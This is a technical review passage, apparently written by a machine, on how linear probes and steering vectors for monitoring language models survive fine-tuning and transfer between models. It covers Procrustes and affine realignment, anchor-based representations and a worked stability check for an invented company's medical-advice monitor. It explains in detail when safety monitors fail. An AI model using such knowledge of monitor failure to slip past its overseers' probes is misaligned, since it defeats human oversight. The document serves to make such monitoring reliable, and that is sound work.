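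How well the brevity edit survived supervised fine-tuning is less certain than the table suggests, because Glass and colleagues don't report how long unedited models' replies were after the same training. They do for RLHF, after which unedited models averaged 95.9 tokens and edited ones 59.4. Supervised fine-tuning may have lengthened SOLAR's replies with or without the edit, and shortened those of the two 8B Llama models, whose replies became even shorter than the edit had made them.

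They attribute the differences between behaviours to the training data. About 0.1% of the supervised examples are refusals, which directly oppose the refusal edit, while few examples directly oppose brevity. This explanation is plausible but untested, since they did not vary the share of opposing examples. The contrast with RLHF is not conclusive either, because that training used different data, fewer steps and a learning rate ten times lower. They also expect that once a behaviour has returned, steering along the same direction again would no longer reverse it, but they have not tried this.

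## Mapping one model's activations onto another's

When a frozen probe fails after a model update, researchers can often repair it without new labels. They run the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. They can use the same method to compare or exchange directions between models that never shared a coordinate system.

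### Fitting a rotation

Let each row of X be the old model's activation for one token, and the same row of X′ the new model's activation for that token, with the average activation subtracted from each matrix. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the matrix R that minimises ‖X′R − X‖² (the sum of squared entries) subject to RᵀR = I, which allows rotations and reflections. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which uses the method to align activations across languages, gives the solution in terms of a singular value decomposition:

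X′ᵀX = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

This follows from expanding the squared error into ‖X′‖² + ‖X‖² − 2 tr(RᵀX′ᵀX). Only the last term depends on R. The trace equals Σ σᵢzᵢᵢ, where the σᵢ are the singular values and the zᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix Z = VᵀRᵀU. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is largest when Z is the identity, which gives R = UVᵀ.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists the method's main requirements. The two spaces must have the same number of dimensions, the inputs must be paired, and the relationship must be close to a rotation. The method also needs roughly as many pairs as dimensions. With fewer pairs, the data don't determine how R maps directions outside their span, and the software fills in that part of R arbitrarily.

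### Fitting an affine map

An affine map can also stretch the space and connect models of different widths. It sends h′ to Th′ + c, and ridge regression chooses T and c to minimise

Σᵢ ‖Th′ᵢ + c − hᵢ‖² + λ‖T‖²

With centred data, T = XᵀX′(X′ᵀX′ + λI)⁻¹. Between two 4,096-dimensional models, T has 16.8 million entries, about twice as many free parameters as a rotation. Researchers can use every token of a text as a pair, so data are easy to collect. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fitted its maps between base models on ten million tokens.

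The penalty λ makes it possible to fit T on fewer pairs, but it shrinks the contribution of low-variance directions most. With n pairs, the map keeps a fraction ns/(ns + λ) of what it would predict without the penalty from a principal direction with variance s. If λ = n, this is 99% for a variance of 100 but only 9% for a variance of 0.1. A probe that relies on low-variance directions may therefore fail on mapped activations even if the map reconstructs activations well overall.

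### Carrying over a probe and a steering vector

Applying the old probe to a mapped activation gives

w·(Th′ + c) + b = (Tᵀw)·h′ + (w·c + b)

so one can compute new weights Tᵀw and a new offset once, and the map adds no cost when the monitor runs. With the ridge formula above, Tᵀw is also exactly what one gets by training a linear regression to predict the old probe's scores from the new activations. For a single probe, realignment therefore amounts to using the old model and its probe to label the texts.

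Transferring a steering vector requires a map in the other direction, from the old model to the new one. If that map is Sh + e, the vector v becomes Sv. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transfers vectors this way, using only the matrix. If the map is a rotation R, both the probe and the steering vector are multiplied by R.

An affine map fitted from model A to model B is generally not the inverse of the map fitted from B to A. If two standardised coordinates have a correlation of 0.6, the best linear prediction of either from the other has a slope of 0.6, so mapping there and back leaves 0.36 of the original length. A steering vector mapped from one model to another can therefore be too short, so its strength has to be tuned again in the new model.

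### Agreement created by the map

A flexible map fitted on too few inputs can make unrelated models appear to agree. With 500 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, an unpenalised affine map can normally send the 500 activations exactly to any other 500, even if the pairs are shuffled. If the two models' mean differences are computed from those same prompts, the map also sends one difference exactly onto the other, so the cosine between the mapped difference and its target is 1 whatever the models represent. Rotations are less flexible but can have a similar problem. If activations varied equally in all directions, 500 of them would be nearly perpendicular to one another and nearly equal in length, so a rotation could bring them close to almost any other such set.

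A map should be fitted on one set of prompts and tested on others, preferably with different templates and topics. The directions should also come from prompts not used to fit the map. A good test for a probe is the correlation between its original scores on the old model's activations and its carried-over scores on the new model's. This test requires no labels. The overall reconstruction error is less informative because a few very large coordinates can dominate it. A map fitted on shuffled pairs provides a baseline.

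A map with lower error isn't always better, even with enough data. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) aligned language models that had each learned a different language. Searching for the nearest activation found the correct counterpart in the other language 0.2% of the time without a map and 88.7% of the time after a rotation. Affine maps had a lower mean squared error than the rotation (0.439 against 0.689) but found the correct counterpart less often. According to the paper, affine maps lower the error by stretching some axes more than others, which distorts the angles.

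### Repairing probes after fine-tuning

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells from the benchmark of frozen probes, covering all four tasks and three updates. For each model, update and layer, Duan fitted one map on unlabelled prompts that were not in the test data. If the frozen probe needed repair, Duan looked for the first step that worked, in order of increasing effort: realignment, recalibrating the scores, training a small classifier on a few labels, and full retraining. Of the 216 cells, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111.

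However, the definition of "repaired" was lenient. A step succeeded if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70. In the main benchmark, no refusal-compliance probe fell below 0.70, so the nine refusal-compliance cells among the 111 had probably met the second condition before any repair. Also, recalibration normally cannot change the AUC, so the finding that no cell needed it does not show that the old alarm thresholds still worked.

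The AUCs themselves are better evidence. The update lowered the personal-information probes' AUCs by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment raised them to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The harmfulness probes recovered to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update. Duan calls the personal-information figures the "best" label-free results, so choosing among maps may have raised them slightly. Random rotations and maps fitted on shuffled pairs made the probes much worse, so the recovery depended on the correct pairing.

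### Probes during continued training

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reports a much faster failure, in which probes trained on one checkpoint fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training for all three seeds. Probes also failed in all six transfers between models with different seeds. In all nine cases, an affine map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs restored performance to the level of a native probe.

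Dingeto doesn't name the model in this test, but the seeds match those of the paper's small transformers, which have 8 layers and 256 dimensions and were trained from scratch on synthetic stories. The result may not hold for the paper's larger model, Pythia-160M, let alone for a chat model with billions of parameters. The base-model probes that Tsatsos tested still worked after training on 800,000 examples.

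Dingeto also compared simpler maps for three of the nine cases, only one of which involved continued training. The other two compared seeds. A rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and nearly full recovery required a non-orthogonal change of rank 16 to 64. The task may account for part of that rank. The stories have slots with up to 20 possible values, and separating 20 values linearly can take 19 directions, so a map of rank 1 or 4 was unlikely to succeed.

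### Describing activations by their similarity to anchors

Relative representations avoid fitting a map altogether. They describe an activation by its similarity to the activations of a fixed set of inputs, called anchors. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, use the angle between activations:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(aₖ))]

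With 300 anchors, a model of any width yields 300 numbers. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations doesn't change these numbers, but shifting the activations or stretching them unevenly does. In the main version, h joins the activations from all layers, so nobody has to match layers between models.

They trained probes on these numbers in one model and applied them unchanged to other models, most of which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. To choose a source probe for each target, they tested the candidates on the other source models. The transferred probes for unsafe replies to BeaverTails prompts had an average AUC of 0.864, compared with 0.949 for anchored probes trained on the target. For predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct, the transferred probes averaged 0.780 and those trained on the target 0.818. On trivia questions, ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B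 and Mistral-7B performed at chance, although both models have 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions.

Transferred probes sometimes failed even though the target model's activations contained the information. On two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, every probe from another model performed near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, while the model's own probe worked well. For mathematical correctness in GPT-OSS-20B, a transferred probe reached 0.524, while a probe trained on the model itself reached 0.787. Even when transfer works on several models, it therefore still has to be tested with labelled data on the next one.

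Bakker and Louizos also tested model updates. They trained probes to detect unsafe XSTest prompts, then fine-tuned two Qwen models on 256 or 512 refusal examples, using LoRA or QLoRA. The next table shows the average loss of AUC over these four updates. "Old anchors" means the anchor activations still come from the original model, and "new anchors" means they were recomputed with the updated model.

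| Model | Ordinary probe, one layer | Old anchors, one layer | New anchors, one layer | Old anchors, six layers | New anchors, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.092 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.047 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.060 | 0.084 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

The six-layer version was the most robust, but the anchors may not be the reason, since the comparison includes no ordinary probe that reads the same six layers. With old anchors, the method isn't protected against rotation, because it compares rotated activations with unrotated ones. New anchors provide that protection, but in the six-layer version they did slightly worse on average.

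The one-layer results are a fairer test of the idea. On the 7B model, probes with old anchors lost more than ordinary probes. Probes with new anchors lost less than ordinary probes in all eight combinations of model and update, though by less than 0.02 on the 7B model. The ordinary probes also lost more here than the median of 0.005 in Duan's benchmark, which qualifies the earlier finding that XSTest probes are stable. But the averages here include all six layers, some of which may have been poor places for a probe.

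### Models trained from different seeds

Two models trained from different seeds don't share a coordinate system, so the raw cosine between their refusal directions doesn't indicate whether the models represent refusal the same way. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides models for studying this, with ten pretraining seeds at each of five sizes.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, fitted rotations between nine independently trained Pythia models with 70 million parameters and 512 dimensions. The distance ‖R − I‖ between a fitted rotation R and the identity averaged 31.99, almost exactly the √(2 × 512) = 32 expected of a random rotation. Since ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R), where d is the number of dimensions, the average cosine between a coordinate axis and its rotated version was about 0.0006. Separate runs therefore shared essentially none of their coordinate system. Between steps 3,000 and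 143,000 of one training run, the distance was 16.81, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.72, so the model kept much of the same coordinate system.

A rotation restores only part of the agreement between seeds. At most layers, an SAE trained on one seed reconstructed another seed's activations worse than a constant average would, and a rotation raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. But reconstruction is a weak test, because in McCann's smaller toy model an SAE reconstructed Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance almost as well as real activations. A better test is how strongly each feature's activity on the same tokens correlates between the two models. The rotation raised that correlation from at most 0.08 to only 0.25–0.44, which fits Dingeto's finding that rotation accounts for about half of the repair.

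McCann's results also show that a raw cosine can be misleading. Before any rotation, features of SAEs trained on models with different seeds had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 with their best matches. If the models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, the best of several thousand matches should have a cosine below 0.2. The cosines may be so high because the SAEs started from the same random weights and kept some of that resemblance. Comparisons of dictionaries across model seeds should therefore vary the SAE seed as well.

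A sound comparison of directions across seeds would fit a rotation between the two models' activations on unlabelled text, estimate the direction in each model from separate prompts, and take the cosine between the two directions after mapping one into the other model's space. The cosine between two estimates from separate prompts within one model would serve as an upper baseline, and the cosine between mapped directions for unrelated concepts as a lower one.

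### Moving steering vectors between models

Steering vectors may transfer between related models without a map. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) computed a vector that reduces repetitive self-checking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Adding it unchanged to two other models raised their accuracy on mathematics problems from 0.662 to 0.816 and from 0.726 to 0.812. Both models were produced by further training of the source model, so they started with its activation coordinates.

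Without that shared origin, an unmapped vector has an unpredictable effect. McCann moved three steering vectors between Pythia seeds, and they changed the next-token probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the model they came from. He calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure captures only the size of the change, so it can't show that the behaviour reversed. He recommends rotating the vectors first because unrotated ones fail, but that doesn't establish that rotated ones work.

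*VERS* (2026) takes a direction that reduces expressions of doubt in Qwen3-1.7B and transfers it to larger Qwen3 models using ridge-regularised affine maps. The mapped direction shortened the reasoning and produced fewer paragraphs expressing doubt at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters, with the steering strength tuned separately for each model. Reading activations transferred less well than steering. A system that describes the small model's activations in words and rebuilds them from the description recovered 63% of their variance, but only 33% to 39% for two larger models. A map can therefore preserve one direction well enough for steering while losing much of the rest of the activation.

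*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* moved vectors that set the language of the reply from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. The moved vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) instead used similarities between the models' output vectors for tokens to steer Llama-3-8B with vectors from 1B and 3B models. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) applies the anchor idea to steering. It averages a direction's anchor coordinates over several source models and rebuilds the direction in a new model from that model's anchor activations.

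Mapping between models of different depths also requires choosing which layers to match. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learned the layer matching for 42 ordered pairs of models from about 1,000 training conversations. Each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers, and restricting it to one made every retrieval measure worse. A steering vector that fails in a new model may therefore have been mapped to the wrong layer.

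### When realignment cannot help

An affine map followed by a linear probe is itself a linear probe on the new activations, so realignment can't do better than the best linear probe for the new model. If a new probe trained on ample labelled data also fails, the information is gone or no longer linearly readable, and no affine map will make the old probe work.

In Dingeto's first example, training pulled a model's activations towards reconstructions made from text descriptions of them. This removed details that probes had previously detected, and newly trained probes failed too, although the model predicted text as well as before. In the second, Pythia-160M had been trained with an extra objective to keep certain words readable from its activations. After 250 steps of fine-tuning without that objective, the average AUC of newly trained probes had fallen from about 0.99 to 0.84. After 2,000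 steps it was 0.80, close to the 0.78 of a model never trained with the objective.

Realignment can also give the wrong answer even when the map fits well, because it trains the new readings to match the old ones. This is more appropriate for a property of the prompt, such as whether it contains a phone number, than for a property of the model, such as whether it believes that an invented company exists. If fine-tuning has changed that belief, a map fitted on texts about the company may recover what the old model believed.

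## A stability check from start to finish

The order of the steps in a stability check matters because each choice affects every later measurement. This section uses an invented company, with invented figures, as its example. The company wants to flag requests for medical advice that reach its customer-service chatbot. It has 400 requests, ten on each of 40 topics, and half of the requests on each topic ask for medical advice. The company uses the difference of means as its direction and hopes to keep using it after the next fine-tuning.

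### Decide what has to stay the same

The company needs the readings to stay the same, even if the direction rotates. If it were steering the model, it would need the effect on behaviour to last. Anyone claiming that training rotated a concept would need to measure the geometry.

Researchers who make this choice late tend to collect evidence for the wrong claim, such as when they offer a high cosine as proof that a monitor works. The reverse mistake is to infer a shared direction from a shared effect. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a steering vector that still worked on a different set of questions, although it aligned with none of the vectors computed from other question sets. That vector came from layer 3, much earlier than the others, so the low cosines may be partly due to the difference in layers.

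### Fix the layer and the coordinates

The layer should be chosen using topics that are left out of the later measurements. Picking the most stable of 30 layers and then reporting its stability on the same data makes it look more stable than it is. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026), a study of sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba, used ten of its 25 topics to choose the layer and the other 15 to measure agreement.

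High agreement alone is also a risky criterion. In one model, the layer with the most reproducible Yoruba "sentiment" direction had an agreement of 0.943, but that direction was nearly identical to one that separates long sentences from short ones (cosine 0.997). Said and colleagues therefore accept a layer only if this overlap is below 0.15.

Sometimes no layer is clearly best. Gangloff looked for the layer that best separated mathematical concepts in each of 30 random halves of his texts. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it was layer 24 for ten halves and layer 60 for the other 20. It is then better to pick a layer by a simple rule, such as the middle of the range that works, and repeat the analysis at a few others. The layer should stay the same after the update, because otherwise a difference in the results could come from the change of layer rather than the change in the model.

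A comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning should divide each coordinate of both versions' activations by that coordinate's standard deviation in the original model. Models without a common ancestor first need a map between their activations. If leaving out a few prompts changes the cosine sharply, a few very large coordinates probably dominate it.

### Split the examples by topic

The company puts 20 topics in each half, computes a direction from each half and takes the cosine between the two directions. The average over 100 random splits is 0.82. By the split-half formula, directions from two independent samples of 400 examples should have a cosine of 2 × 0.82/1.82 = 0.90. The full estimate has a cosine of √0.90, or about 0.95, with the direction that unlimited examples of this kind would give.

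A random split of the requests would put every topic in both halves and might raise the agreement to 0.95.

Which examples to keep together when splitting the data depends on the claim being tested. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had two language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. Directions from disjoint halves of the 1,000 stories per concept had a cosine similarity of 0.99, but directions from the two writers' stories had a similarity of only about 0.87. That is an angle of 30°, nearly as large as the change distillation caused in the models that Tsatsos studied. Yet a direction from one writer's stories classified the other's almost perfectly, with a median AUC of at least 0.993. A direction has to stay stable across writers to support a claim about a concept in general, but it may not need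 to if it is used as a monitor.

Classification also works with far fewer examples than a stable direction requires. With eight stories per concept, Scherbakov and colleagues found median AUCs of 0.81 to 0.93, but agreement between two such directions was only 0.39 to 0.47. Someone who needs the geometry and finds agreement this low should collect more examples before going further.

### Choose one direction or a subspace

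A difference of means is a single direction, and the company can use it on its own. A subspace is better when a concept has several components, or when the directions come from PCA and have similar eigenvalues, which lets them mix. The company then has to choose the subspace's dimension.

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give one rule, in a method for making a model answer in Hindi or Spanish by default. They take SAE activations for the same meanings in English and the target language, subtract one from the other, and compute the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the differences. From these they calculate the effective rank, with the formula given earlier for SAE features but using the squares of the singular values. They round this up and compare it with the position of the largest ratio σᵢ/σᵢ₊₁ within a fixed maximum. The smaller of the two numbers is the dimension. Here is what the rule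 does with three invented spectra, if the maximum is 5:

| Singular values | Effective rank | Largest ratio comes after | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 3, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4 | 3.3 | the 2nd | 2 |
| 10, 9, 8.2, 7.4, 6.7, 6.0 | 5.7 | the 5th | 5 |
| 10, 9, 8.2, 7.4, 6.7, 6.1 | 5.7 | the 1st | 1 |

The first spectrum has a clear gap, and the rule finds it. The other two have none, and raising the last value from 6.0 to 6.1 changes the rule's output from 5 to 1. Because the rule always returns a number, the number alone does not show whether a gap exists.

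Resampling can check the choice of dimension. Saha and colleagues compute the subspace overlap between bootstrap resamples to choose layers, but one can compute the same overlap for each dimension k. For the first spectrum, the overlap should be unreliable at k = 1, because the top two values, 10 and 9, are close. It should be high at k = 2 and fall at k = 3, to about 0.67 if two directions recur and the third is arbitrary.

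Statisticians have combined the two kinds of evidence in a single score, the "ladle" estimator of Luo and Li. As *Fréchet Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Random Objects* (2020) sets it out, one part of the score depends on the (k + 1)th singular value and is large when k leaves out something important. The other part is the bootstrap average of

1 − |det(BᵀB*)|

where the columns of B and B* are the first k singular vectors of the original data and of a resample. The determinant is, up to its sign, the product of the cosines of the principal angles, so this part is large when the cut falls between nearly equal values. After rescaling both parts, one picks the k with the smallest sum. It is worth confirming the choice on disjoint halves, with topics kept whole and the chance overlap beside each figure.

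When there is no clear gap, the data don't single out one dimension. One can then choose k to suit its purpose, for instance the smallest k beyond which held-out readings stop improving, and show the results for neighbouring values too. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, chose two dimensions partly because removing larger subspaces had more side effects on other behaviours. That is a reasonable criterion, but it doesn't make the subspace reproducible. Their bootstrap overlaps, between 0.33 and 0.69, are far above chance, but an overlap of 0.33 could mean that one direction turned by 36° and the other was lost entirely. If one direction is enough, a difference of means avoids the problem.

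### Compare with chance and with control directions

The company finds the chance level by shuffling the labels within each topic and recomputing the cosine between halves. The shuffled cosines lie between −0.15 and 0.15, so variation in the activations alone does not explain the observed 0.82.

Control directions help show whether the medical direction behaves differently from directions for other features of the same prompts. The company builds three by the same method, one each for whether a request is longer than the median, whether it opens with a question word and whether it names a product. Before the update, a high cosine between a control direction and the medical direction would suggest that the monitor partly detects length or phrasing. After the update, the controls show how far directions turn in general. If they all turn by about 30°, a 30° turn of the medical direction is no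 evidence that training affected medical advice in particular.

For this second use, the labels need to mark a real difference between the prompts. A direction computed from shuffled labels doesn't converge as prompts are added, so a new set of prompts gives a completely different direction even if the model hasn't changed.

If a direction is going to be named after a concept, its dependence on specific words should be tested separately. Scherbakov and colleagues took ten concept pairs, replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns, and recomputed the directions. At the main layer they tested, eight of the ten new directions had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original, but the one for "utilitarian push" fell to 0.78. Replacing 60 other words left every cosine at 0.98 or more. A direction that changed much more than these did would be better described as a detector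 of certain words.

### Test readings and effects on new topics

The company scores requests about topics that it didn't use to find the direction or choose the layer. The AUC is 0.95, and the company sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless requests raise an alarm. It also trains a classifier on the text alone, because if that classifier did as well, the activations would be adding nothing.

A steering test needs at least three conditions: no vector, the vector, and a control vector of the same length. Scherbakov and colleagues had a language model rate each reply for the concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency, and combined the ratings so that a zero on any of them gives a total of zero. The relevance and fluency ratings are necessary. When the researchers steered Qwen3-8B towards the opposite of each concept, at the highest strength and the layer that worked best, 47% of its replies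 became repetitive, and a count of concept words alone could have scored some of those replies as successes.

It also helps to know the smallest change the test could detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures how much its readings vary when nothing has changed before comparing fine-tuned models. With 30 question stems, the smallest drift it would detect 80% of the time was about 3 percentage points in one comparison and about 8 in two others. A "no change" result from such a test rules out only large changes.

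### Repeat after the update

After fine-tuning, the company collects 400 new requests on 40 new topics and computes a new direction. Its cosine with the old one is 0.80, which looks like a turn of 37°. But two samples of this size would agree at only about 0.90 if the model had not changed at all. If the new model's halves also agree at 0.82, the correction is

0.80/√(0.90 × 0.90) = 0.89

and the turn is 27°. The denominator is the geometric mean of the agreement expected within each model. Psychologists have long corrected correlations between unreliable tests in this way. If the new model's halves agreed at only 0.70, the corrected cosine would be 0.93 and the turn 22°, so the agreement has to be measured in both models.

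The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the half-agreement. If the halves shared topics and agreed at 0.95, the sampling error would look negligible, and the company would report a turn of 35°. If the true half-agreement could be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.86 in both models, the turn could be anywhere from 24° to 30°, before counting the uncertainty in the 0.80. When agreement is low, the correction becomes useless. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* describes a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, in which the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72.

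The new requests can also be of a different kind from the old ones. The company can check this by running both sets through the old model and comparing the two directions. If they agree at 0.90, the sets are comparable. If they agree at 0.80, the change in requests accounts for the whole difference, and there is no evidence of drift.

The company's three control directions turn by 20° to 31° after the same correction, so the medical direction's turn is ordinary. The company cares more that the old direction, applied unchanged, has an AUC of 0.94 on the new model. But the share of harmless requests above the old threshold has risen from 1% to 3%, so the company keeps the direction and resets the threshold.

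### When both models read the same prompts

Dividing by 0.90 is wrong if the company runs the original 400 requests through both models. The correction assumes that the two estimates have unrelated errors, but an unusual request distorts both directions similarly when both models receive it. If the update changes nothing, for example, the two directions are identical and their cosine is 1. Dividing by 0.90 then gives 1.11, which is impossible because a cosine can't exceed 1.

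More generally, let ρ be the cosine between the two true directions, r the squared length of each sampling error relative to its true direction, and κ the cosine between the two errors. The expected cosine between the estimates is about

(ρ + rκ)/(1 + r)

With new prompts, κ is about zero, and multiplying the measured cosine by 1 + r recovers ρ. If the same prompts are reused, κ is not zero, and this correction can overestimate ρ. In the company's case, r = 0.11 and ρ = 0.89, which corresponds to a real turn of 27°. If κ = 0.8, the measured cosine is 0.88, and multiplying it by 1.11 gives 0.98, so the turn would appear to be only 12°.

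Said and colleagues saw this with real texts when they compared sentiment directions from Hausa and Yoruba sentences with directions from the same sentences after translation into English and back. All 15 cosines were above the correction's limit for two noisy estimates of one direction. They warn that the errors in the two estimates may have been correlated because the sentences shared content.

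The cosine needs no correction if the errors turn as far as the true direction does (κ = ρ), because the formula then gives ρ. Gangloff's data suggest that this can happen, although he compared neighbouring layers rather than models. His concept vectors had cosines of 0.88 to 0.90 from one layer to the next, and so did "pseudo-concepts" built from randomly drawn texts, which contain little but sampling error.

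A safer remedy is to cross the halves. Split the prompts by topic into A and B, compute the old model's directions o_A and o_B and the new model's n_A and n_B, and compare only directions from different prompts:

½[cos(o_A, n_B) + cos(o_B, n_A)] / √(cos(o_A, o_B) · cos(n_A, n_B))

All four cosines come from halves of the same size, so the split-half formula isn't needed. For the company, the crossed cosines would average 0.73 and the cosines within each model would be 0.82, which again gives a corrected cosine of 0.89. Tsatsos, who used the same prompts for both models, also computed a noise-corrected cosine from 200 splits. The corrected cosine stayed within 0.03 of the plain one for the safety direction and all his controls, so sampling error explains little of the rotation he found.

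Papers often report cosines without saying whether the directions were computed from the same prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of at least 0.998 between probe directions in three post-trained versions of Olmo, and 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) between those versions and the base model. With independent prompts, a cosine of 0.998 would require an r of at most 0.002, so the versions very probably shared their prompts. Dividing the 0.72 by a split-half figure would then underestimate the change in direction.

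### What to report for each use

No single cosine or AUC value separates stable from unstable directions in every case, so the cut-off should depend on how much harm errors would do. If the company's chatbot receives 10,000 harmless requests a day, the rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to 3% adds 200 false alarms a day. That may be acceptable if people review the flagged requests, but not if the system blocks them automatically. Whoever runs the check should choose the cut-off before seeing the results.

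| Use | What must be stable | What to measure | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a concept | The direction, across new topics and writers | Cosine between halves split by topic or writer, and after masking distinctive words | What the halves kept together, the agreement expected at full sample size, and cosines with controls such as length |
| Monitoring | The readings, including those near the threshold | AUC, false alarms and recall of the unchanged probe on new topics | All three with intervals, beside a newly trained probe and a text-only classifier |
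| Steering | The effect on behaviour | Behaviour, relevance and fluency with the old vector, a control vector and no vector | The change from unsteered replies at each strength, and the smallest change the test could detect |
| Comparing models | The angle, after allowing for sampling error | Cosine between directions from different prompts, and agreement within each model | Raw and corrected cosines with intervals, whether the models shared prompts, and how far control directions turned |
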